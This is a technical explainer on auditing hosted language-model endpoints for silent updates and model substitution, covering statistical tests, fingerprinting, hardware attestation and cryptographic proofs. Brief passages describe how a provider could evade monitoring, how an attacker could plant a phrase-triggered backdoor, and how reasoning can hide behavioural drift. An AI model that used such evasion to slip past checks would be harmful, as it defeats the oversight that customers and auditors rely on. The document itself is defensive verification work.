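Of the 37 suspected changes this monitoring found, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, each closed-model endpoint had about 0.27 suspected changes a year and each open-weight endpoint about 1.08. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it fixed, but customers who rent one from a hosting company seem to get less stability than those who rent a closed model.

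Monitoring detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all endpoints, one would expect about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. So OpenAI's endpoints were probably steadier than average, at least for large shifts. The platform matters as well as the model, since the monitoring did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

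Some of the 37 changes may have been trivial. On one endpoint at the hosting company Chutes, the listed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone made a superficial change to the tokenizer.

### Prompts with nearly tied answers

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gets similar sensitivity from the answers alone. It uses border inputs, prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied.

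Border inputs become very sensitive at low temperatures. If only two tokens are possible and one has a score $d$ higher than the other, the model picks it with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of that token goes from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%. A prompt with a clear winner is useless at low temperatures, because a token that leads by a full point will still win after such a small change.

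Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but computers round the scores, and when two scores are close, the usual fluctuations can put either one ahead. The researchers looked for border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping any prompt that produced more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 102 of 131 endpoints. They then recorded a baseline by sending each chosen prompt 50 more times. Setup cost less than half a cent for each endpoint they went on to monitor.

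Each later check uses five border inputs and sends each one three times. Suppose that the two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed. Whatever the first answer is, the second and third both match it with probability $\frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$. So a single prompt often gives three identical answers by chance. If the retailer raised an alarm whenever any of the five prompts did so, 76% of its checks would be false alarms. If it waited until all five did, the false-alarm rate would be

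$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

or about once in 1,000 checks. An update that broke all five ties would trigger this alarm every time. An update that broke only three would trigger it in one check out of 16, because the other two prompts would also have to give identical answers by chance.

Real ties are often uneven, which makes this simple rule less reliable. If one token has a 90% chance, three answers are identical 73% of the time, and five such prompts would each give three identical answers in about 21% of checks. The researchers therefore measure how far the new answers are from the baseline proportions, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. Three identical answers are a distance of 0.5 from an even tie, but only 0.1 from a 90–10 split if they are the usual answer. The result of a check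 is the average distance over the five prompts.

### Eight changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, or about 1,200 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,024, they could have expected about one false alarm, so they counted a change only if the average distance had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Four false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely. With this rule, the retailer would wait four days to confirm a change and would miss a fault that lasted three.

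Eight endpoints changed by this standard, and a public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for an old Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Endpoints for an older DeepSeek model, `DeepSeek-V3-0324`, also changed at two other hosts. Together had redirected that model to DeepSeek V3.1 on January 23, and the researchers suggest, without confirmation, that the other hosts may have made a similar swap.

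Eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from the logprob study. This doesn't show that silent changes are becoming more common, because eight is a small number and the two studies monitored different endpoints with different alarm rules.

A border input usually stops being one after the model changes, so the retailer would have to find new ones before it could continue monitoring. It couldn't reuse another model's border inputs, because they are hardly more likely than any other prompt to be border inputs for this model.

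### How small a change the tests can detect

To compare tests fairly, researchers need models that have changed by known amounts. Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. It fine-tunes some copies for between 1 and 512 steps, each on a single conversation. In others, it deletes some of the weights or adds random noise to the weights. The first study used five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the border-input study used nine with up to 9 billion and a wider range of changes.

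The researchers score each test by its AUC, which is the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has 1.

| Test | Study | AUC | Cost per year, sampling hourly at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprob | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Logprob | 0.878 | $332 |
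| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers | Logprob | 0.670 | $146 |
| Border-input tracking | Border-input | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | Border-input | 0.88 | $67 |

Logprob tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, because the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap. Its cost advantage is much clearer, although 14 cents a year pays for only one short request an hour, so a test that needs ten new responses would have to look back over ten hours. Collecting ten new responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, close to the $2.20 that border-input tracking costs for a complete check every hour.

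Logprob tracking reliably detected a change when about one in a thousand of a model's weights had been deleted. The algebra questions did so only when about one in sixteen had been deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half had. Border-input tracking had an AUC of 0.87 even for models fine-tuned for a single step.

A test with an AUC of 0.9 could still miss many of the smaller changes at a strict alarm threshold, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including lenient ones that would produce 120 false alarms a day. These results also come from models far smaller than the ones most companies rent.

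Small adapters were hard to detect with all the tests in the logprob study. An adapter can adjust the weights only in a limited number of directions, so it changes the model less than ordinary fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight. In one small Qwen model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. TinyChange trains its adapters very gently, so the adapters that companies use may be easier to detect. But someone who wanted to change a model's behavior unnoticed would have a reason to use a small adapter.

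### Comparing whole answers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a tool that works with any endpoint that returns text. It sends the same set of prompts many times and summarizes the answers statistically in a behavioral fingerprint, which it can compare with later ones. One fingerprint takes 800 requests, each a few tokens long. Unlike border inputs, the prompts are the same for every endpoint and don't need replacing after a change.

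The program first turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers end up close together. It then measures the energy distance between the old answers $X$ and the new answers $Y$ to each prompt:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one. The other two terms subtract the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones, because answers vary even when the model stays the same.

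For example, suppose the model can answer only "refund" or "replacement", and the two are a distance of 1 apart. Half the old answers were "refund" and half were "replacement", so two picked at random differ half the time, and their average distance is 0.5. If the new answers are split the same way, the energy distance is $2(0.5) - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. If the new answers are all "refund", it is $2(0.5) - 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. Stability Monitor adds up the energy distances for all the prompts and uses a permutation test, like the one for logprobs, to judge whether the total is unusual.

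It deals with repeated testing by using e-values to combine the evidence from successive fingerprints. An e-value works like the payout from a fair $1 bet that the model has changed. If nothing has changed, the average payout is at most $1. A gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting all the winnings on such bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts. So the retailer could check every hour and raise an alarm at $100, with at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

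A standard formula for converting a $p$-value into the payout on a one-dollar bet is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A $p$-value of 0.01 pays 5 dollars, so three in a row turn one dollar into 125 dollars. An unremarkable $p$-value of 0.5 pays about 71 cents. The guarantee requires every bet to be fair whatever the earlier results were. Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could make all the later comparisons look suspicious. Recording a larger baseline would reduce this risk.

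Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing a model on their own server while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour:

| Change | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Qwen replaced with Llama, a different family of models | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 replaced with Qwen 3 | 1 |
| Different software for running the model | 1 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 1 |
| Temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

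The temperature change shows why combining evidence is useful. It was too small for one comparison to detect, but the evidence built up over 18 hours.

Live endpoints varied much more. In November 2025, the researchers monitored Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several hosts. Moonshot's own endpoint never triggered an alarm, while nearly every new fingerprint from the host DeepInfra did. Alarms that frequent can't help the retailer spot a particular change, though the retailer might take them as a reason to choose another host. The researchers note that a provider may spread requests over different kinds of hardware, which makes the endpoint always somewhat unstable.

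### What an alarm leaves open

None of the three methods can identify the cause of a change. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm for a Kimi K2 endpoint at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. The alarm was correct, but the retailer couldn't have distinguished this switch from an attack from outside. Other providers may be less open, since none of the four that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed a change.

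More sensitive tests also detect more harmless changes. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that different programs for running the same model produce slightly different logprobs even when they choose the same tokens. A routine software upgrade could therefore set off an alarm in logprob tracking without changing any answer customers see. The retailer should respond to an alarm by immediately running its own refund tests rather than switching the agent off.

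A lack of alarms is also weak evidence in some cases. Logprob tracking and border-input tracking usually measure only the first token, so they would miss a provider making its model end answers sooner during busy periods. They could also miss a fault that affects only some servers. If 16% of requests reached a faulty server, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, the average logprobs would move only 16% as far as they would if every request did. An attacker could also design a backdoor that has almost no effect until a particular phrase appears in the prompt.

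A dishonest provider could also learn to recognize the tests, since few real customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token. It could then answer them from the old model or return saved logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because customers might find inconsistencies elsewhere and the discovery would do more damage than an undisclosed update. The retailer can make its tests harder to recognize by choosing its own secret prompts. It can choose from many, because the longest of the 16 prompts in the logprob study performed only about 1% better than the shortest. It should also send them from the account that its agent uses, in case the provider treats accounts differently.

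Providers can make monitoring harder without intending to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted requests for a single token. This would raise the yearly cost of hourly logprob sampling from 14 cents to about $1.70, which is still cheap.

### Newer models give testers less to work with

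A bigger obstacle is that many of the newest models don't offer the settings that the cheap tests need. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and logprobs from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so neither logprob tracking nor border-input tracking at low temperature will work with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow requests without reasoning, and the guide implies that those requests can still use both settings.

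Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting too. Reasoning is always on in both models, and reasoning tokens count toward the output limit, so a test that limits output to one token could end before the model writes any visible text.

For these models, the retailer has to compare complete answers, as Stability Monitor does, and pay for the reasoning each time. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If each of the 800 requests used 200 tokens, one fingerprint would cost $6.40. A daily fingerprint would cost about $2,300 a year, and an hourly one about $56,000. Reusing the 100 answers from the daily refund test would be cheaper, because the retailer already pays for them. It could compute the energy distance between those answers and the ones in its baseline, and might notice a change in wording or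 length before the error rate moved. With fewer answers, it would take longer to detect a small change.

Reasoning can also hide a change from a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured the behavior of models that had been deliberately altered by known amounts. A few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the change, while meaningless filler text instead of reasoning hid much less. The paper recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off, though it leaves open whether the effect is as strong in larger models.

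The retailer can follow that advice with a model like GPT-6 Luna, but with GPT-6 Astra the closest it can get is to run some of its tests at the lowest reasoning level. This is worth doing even if the agent normally uses a higher level, because the retailer may later lower the level to save money, and a change that had no visible effect at the higher level could then start to affect refunds.

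## Testing whether a hosted model is the one claimed

Monitoring an endpoint over time can't expose a host that served the wrong model from the first day, because nothing changes. To catch that, the retailer needs to compare the endpoint with a trusted copy of the model it is paying for (the reference model).

Suppose the second approved model in the retailer's manifest has open weights, and the retailer rents it from a hosting company. The host could save money by running a smaller or older model, or a quantized copy of the right one, while charging for the original. To check, the retailer can download the publisher's signed weights, rent a GPU for a few hours and generate reference answers itself. With a closed model, the only possible reference is the developer's endpoint, which helps if the retailer buys through a reseller but not if it buys from the developer.

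Asking a model what it is isn't a reliable test of its identity. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that open-weight models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or precision. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama generally overrode even its answers about family and developer.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the reference model and the endpoint, then test whether both sets could have come from one source. They measure how alike two answers $y$ and $y'$ are by counting the positions where both have the same character:

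$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

For example, "refund" and "return" match at three positions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. With reference answers $X$ and endpoint answers $Y$, it is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

This statistic has the same form as Stability Monitor's energy distance but uses similarity instead of distance. It is also close to zero if both sets come from the same model, and a permutation test shows whether chance could explain a larger value.

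In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77% against quantized and watermarked models when it could compare tokens. Most endpoints return only text, so the test has to compare characters, which is harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character test always caught a 4-bit copy but caught an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

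In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those of Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together, which the paper discloses. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to be evidence about those companies today, but they showed that a customer could run such a check.

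The researchers didn't show why the endpoints differed. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's, but Perplexity could have been serving a different model or just using a lower temperature than they had requested.

### Ranking one answer per prompt

Customers rarely ask the same question ten times, so a dishonest host could recognize the test and answer it with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question to the endpoint only once. The questions can be ordinary ones, such as the retailer's customer messages with personal details removed.

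For each question, the retailer also generates 100 answers with the reference model, then scores all 101. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks the reference model gave its tokens. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0, and one that alternates between first and fourth choices scores about 0.69.

The retailer next works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If $b$ of them have a lower score and $e$ have the same score, the result is

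$$r = \frac{b + u\,e}{100}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

An endpoint answer that scores above 83 of the 100 reference answers gets 0.83. If the endpoint runs the reference model, every value from 0 to 1 is about equally likely, so about 25 of 100 questions should give a result in each quarter of the range. A different model tends to pick tokens that the reference model ranks lower, which pushes too many results toward 1. To measure the unevenness, the test sorts the $n$ results from lowest to highest and compares the $k$-th one, $r_{(k)}$, with the value it would have if they were evenly spaced:

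$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-\frac12}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

In the experiments, this usually worked better than MMD with the same number of requests. It was also poor at detecting 8-bit copies, and for two of the three models tested, it flagged them about as often as it flagged the original.

The rank test was less easily misled by formatting than MMD. MMD flagged a Mistral model hosted on Hugging Face every time, while the rank test detected little difference. MMD flagged the model because each answer was missing a space at the start. This shifts every later character by one position, so " refund" and "refund" don't match at any position. When the researchers put the space back, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

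Both tests assume that the endpoint and the reference model use the same temperature and other settings. Zhu and colleagues found that their test also detects a different temperature, so it can fail even when the model is the one claimed. They consider this sensitivity an advantage, since a customer who asks for a certain temperature should get it.

### Why honest hosts give different answers

A host has to make several choices that the weights don't determine, and it often doesn't document them:

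- It may cut off unlikely tokens, for example by sampling only from the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability.
- It may apply a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token already in the answer. At temperature 1, a penalty of 1.5 cuts a repeated token's odds by a factor of about 4.5.
- It may add a default system prompt or use an older chat template.
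- It may store the weights in 8 bits, sometimes openly.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that even the developer of the Qwen models appears to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own platform. A test designed for no penalty could therefore wrongly flag the developer's own model as a fake.

The test therefore has to accept many legitimate configurations. One way to do this is to measure how far each one is from the reference and set the alarm threshold above the largest distance. This prevents false alarms but can also let a real substitution through.

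### When the host substitutes only some answers

Substitution is harder to detect if the host sends most requests to the right model and a few to a cheaper one. If a fraction $\rho$ of the answers come from the substitute, the mixture's MMD is $\rho^2$ times what full substitution would give, because MMD is a squared distance. With 10% substitution, the MMD is a hundredth of its full-substitution value.

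Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models. When 20% of the answers came from the copies, the MMD test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an endpoint serving only the claimed model.

Counting individual strange answers avoids some of this loss, because the number of answers from the substitute falls in proportion to $\rho$ rather than $\rho^2$. API-TAIL, published in October 2026, counts them in three steps. Like the rank test, it needs the weights but only one answer per prompt.

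**Score how surprising each answer is.** A token's surprisal is its logprob under the claimed model with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, "refund", "replacement" and "credit" had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. The model's average surprisal at that point is 0.83, because it usually picks "refund". For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score adds up how far each token's surprisal $s_t$ exceeds the average $H_t$, then divides by the standard deviation one would expect:

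$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

A one-word answer of "credit" scores 2.4. Two equally unlikely choices in a row score 3.4.

**The retailer fits one temperature to the whole batch.** If the host samples at a higher temperature than the retailer expected, all its answers will be somewhat more surprising. The retailer recomputes the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. This corrects for differences that affect every answer, including some caused by penalties and default prompts. A substitute model that writes a tenth of the answers can't shift the fit much. In one setting, it moved the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57, so its strangest answers still stood out.

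**The retailer counts the answers that still score above 3.** To decide how many are too many, it runs the claimed model itself under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including penalties, a default prompt and less precise weights. For each configuration, it simulates many honest audits and finds the count that only 5% of them exceed. It uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200.

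### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested it on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 endpoints they considered honest. Each audit used 200 requests. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and all but three of the 52 results were below 1%.

The researchers classified these endpoints as honest based on the hosts' descriptions and a short check of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting, so their honesty isn't certain. They set aside ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or didn't apply the temperature setting. Several of those would have failed often. One that openly adds a system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If the retailer's host does any of these things, the retailer should add that configuration to the calibration or choose another host.

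To measure power, the researchers replaced 10% of the claimed model's answers with real answers from other models:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, answers of up to 30 tokens | Power, answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
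| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When the outside host supplied it, doubling the number of requests raised the power sharply, to 62% for short answers and 93% for long ones. With long answers from the developer's platform, the power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This difference probably comes from how the two hosts run the model, since the outside host's long answers were much easier to catch.

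This is an awkward gap, because a host that forgets to upgrade, or puts it off, would be serving exactly that kind of substitute.

In the same tests with short answers, MMD and the rank test had zero power against 10% substitution. However, the researchers had adapted both tests, which weakens the case against them. They set the thresholds high enough to cover all the legitimate configurations and, in the main comparison, gave MMD only two answers per prompt. A separate check with ten answers per prompt also gave zero power. So the older tests work poorly when the settings are unknown, but they may still work for a retailer that knows exactly how its host runs the model.

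One audit cost at most 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU, so the retailer can repeat a failed audit with new prompts before accusing anyone. If the two results are independent, the honest endpoint that fails most often would fail both audits about once in 200 attempts, while a cheating host that fails one audit 69% of the time would fail both about 48% of the time.

A failed audit also doesn't show what share of requests the host sends to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that estimates this share, but only as a lower bound. When a different model answered every request, the estimate averaged 53%.

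### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A cheaper check, which doesn't need the weights, relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random and that their biases differ. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, Llama 3.3 favored 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. He combined the answers to ten such questions in four languages into a fingerprint and compared fingerprints from different endpoints.

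With all 40 questions, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that when the threshold is set to make both kinds of mistake equally common, it rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of wrong ones. A smaller audit of 240 requests has an error rate of 9.5% and costs a few cents at most. The method needs only a trusted endpoint for comparison, so the retailer could use it to check a closed model bought through a reseller. But it doesn't work for models that always reason before answering, and a substitute that answered only a tenth of the requests would barely change the fingerprint.

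In 10 of 34 comparisons, two hosts of the same model differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Bruckner doesn't treat this as evidence of fraud, since updated weights or disclosed quantization could explain the differences. He also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model.

### What a cooperating host can prove

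A host that wants customers to trust it can supply better evidence than a statistical test of its answers:

| Method | What the host supplies | Does the customer need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A record of its software, signed by the server's chips | No |
| TOPLOC | A short summary of the model's internal values | Yes |
| Token-DiFR | Control over the random numbers used in sampling | Yes |
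| Cryptographic proof | A mathematical proof for each answer | No |

### Hardware attestation

The chip's manufacturer gives each processor its own private key. When the server starts, the processor computes a digest of the software the server loads. The customer's software sends a random number, and the processor signs the digest and the number together, which stops the host from replaying an old signed digest. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the digest with the approved one.

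Attestation can establish which model answered only if the digest covers the weights as well as the program. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the attested machine, or the host could show the customer one server and answer from another. The customer has to trust the chip manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key from a chip. Someone also has to have examined the software, because a digest identifies a program but doesn't show what it does.

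Attestation adds much less work than a cryptographic proof, but as Cai and colleagues point out, it works only if providers adopt it. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have supported attestation since the H100, and Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features. The retailer would have to ask its provider whether it offers attestation and what the signed record covers.

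### Checking the model's internal values

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a summary of the model's calculation. After every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values from the last hidden layer, which the model uses to compute its token scores. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, so they stay nearly the same on different GPUs.

The host finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its 128 coefficients at two bytes each. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes per value. With one more number needed for decoding, the polynomial takes 258 bytes for 32 tokens.

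The customer runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. In the experiments, the check identified a different model, a lower precision or an added system prompt, even a short one, without error. The check added about a quarter of a millisecond per token to the host's work. However, the margin was small for 8-bit calculations, and slight fine-tuning would be harder to detect.

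*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used it while training a model with answers from computers the company didn't control. Prime Intellect checked a random sample of the work, up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced it, and penalized anyone who failed.

A host can cheat by generating an answer with a small model and then running it once through the large model to get valid internal values. The summary of those values shows that the large model processed the text, but it doesn't show which model generated it.

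### Checking the random choices

Token-DiFR, from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, closes that gap by checking how the host chose each token. Many programs for running models choose a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to each score $\ell_i$ and picking the largest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The random numbers come from a seed, so a customer who chooses the seed and has the weights can recompute the totals and see which token the host should have returned. Suppose the scores for "refund", "replacement" and "credit" are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are −0.5, 1.2 and 0.3. The totals are 1.5, 2.2 and 0.3, so an honest host returns "replacement". If the host returns "credit", there is a gap of 1.9 between that token's total and the highest one. Rounding can change the order of two nearly tied totals, but the resulting gap is tiny. A few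 large gaps or many medium ones therefore point to a real difference.

In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest host's tokens matched exactly. The method could reliably detect a 4-bit copy of the model from about 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect that the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits. The method adds no work for the host, but the host must let customers set the seed and must use a known sampling program. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, already supports this.

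At temperature 0, the random numbers don't matter, so a customer can use the method without the host's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq and SiliconFlow matched the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

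The retailer could run this check on its second model today. It would catch mistakes like an old template, but a dishonest host could evade it by using the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

### Cryptographic proofs

To use cryptographic proofs, the host first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a digest does. With each answer, it then sends a proof that it computed the answer correctly using those weights. The customer can check the proof without repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights, so a developer could use one for a closed model.

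These proofs used to be far too slow, but they have quickly become faster. *Sable* (November 2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, or about 30 to 50 seconds for 2,000 tokens on one GPU. The same proof would take about half an hour at the rate of zkLLM, a system from 2024. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, another 2026 system, hides them and takes a similar amount of time per active parameter.

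Sable's figures imply that zkLLM's 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens. If so, the widely repeated estimate of 18 days for 2,000 tokens is too high, because it multiplies the 803 seconds by the number of tokens.

A GPU doing 400 trillion operations a second could run 2,000 tokens through the same Qwen model in about a third of a second, so proving takes very roughly 100 times as long. That is much less than the 10,000-fold overhead that Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025, but proving is still too slow to do for every customer message. Proofs on ordinary processors are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 model.

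*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that trades some certainty for speed. The host commits to all the model's internal values but reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 6 milliseconds and the customer's check takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove an answer from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes.

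If the retailer's closed-model provider offered proofs or attestation, the retailer could record an identifier for the weights in its manifest and check that each answer came from the weights it had tested. It would still have to trust the developer's account of how those weights were made.

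## Accepting a change and moving the baseline

An audit, a signature check or a daily test can show the retailer that something has changed. Someone then has to decide what to do, often within hours and without knowing the cause. The decision is easier if the retailer has agreed beforehand which questions to ask and what to do for each answer.

### Five questions about a change

1. Did the component's owner announce the change, somewhere other than in the changed component itself?
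2. Does the identity check out? A file should have the expected signer and come from the usual workflow. A hosted model should report the approved model ID.
3. Does the content match the stated purpose? For example, a bug fix has no obvious need for a new install script.
4. Does the new version ask for new permissions, such as another credential, network address, tool or piece of customer data?
5. Does its behavior stay within limits that the retailer set before testing it?

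The retailer should test the behavior of a package or model file last, because malicious code can do damage as soon as a test runs it.

| Answers | Decision |
|---|---|
| All five are satisfactory | Approve |
| Identity and content are fine, but the owner announced nothing, the behavior is hard to test, or the change needs a new permission for a good reason | Limited trial |
| Identity and content are fine, but the behavior is outside the limits | Roll back and tell the owner |
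| The identity is wrong or missing, the stated purpose doesn't explain the content, or nobody can justify a new permission | Incident investigation |

An investigation starts with containment. The retailer saves a copy of the changed files and the logs, because a rollback could destroy them. It then stops the component, restores the approved version, and replaces every credential the component could read. It doesn't need to find out whether anyone meant harm until these steps are done.

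The retailer can't inspect the content of a change to a hosted model, and the change is usually live before anyone notices it. The retailer should therefore tighten the agent's refund limits as soon as it has good evidence of a change, and relax them once the model has passed its tests.

Applied to some past changes, the procedure works unevenly:

| Change | Question with a bad answer | Decision |
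|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Content: a file that runs automatically and isn't in the source | Investigation |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Content: an extra recipient for every email | Investigation |
| semver 6.3.1, an honest security fix published by hand | Identity: weaker evidence of origin than before | Investigation, which should end quickly |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Behavior, if the limits covered flattery | Rollback |
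| xz 5.6.0 | None, unless a reviewer understood the altered build script | Approval, wrongly |

### Most alarms will be false

Malicious changes are rare, so even a good test mostly flags honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large company receives 10,000 changes in a year and 5 of them are malicious. Its test catches 90% of the malicious changes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The number of alarms is

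$$0.90 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 9{,}995 \approx 4.5 + 499.8 \approx 504$$

Only 4 or 5 of these alarms are real, which is less than 1%. If each alarm took 20 minutes to review, the company would spend about 168 hours reviewing them all.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent. This means that an honest change that sets off the first check is no more likely than any other honest change to set off the second, and that a malicious change that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If each additional check has the same error rates, the results are:

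| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Malicious changes flagged | Honest changes flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Two | 4.1 | 25 | 14% |
| Three | 3.6 | 1.2 | 74% |

However, two checks together miss 19% of malicious changes, compared with 10% for one. The company should therefore use the second check to decide which alarms to investigate first, but still investigate the rest.

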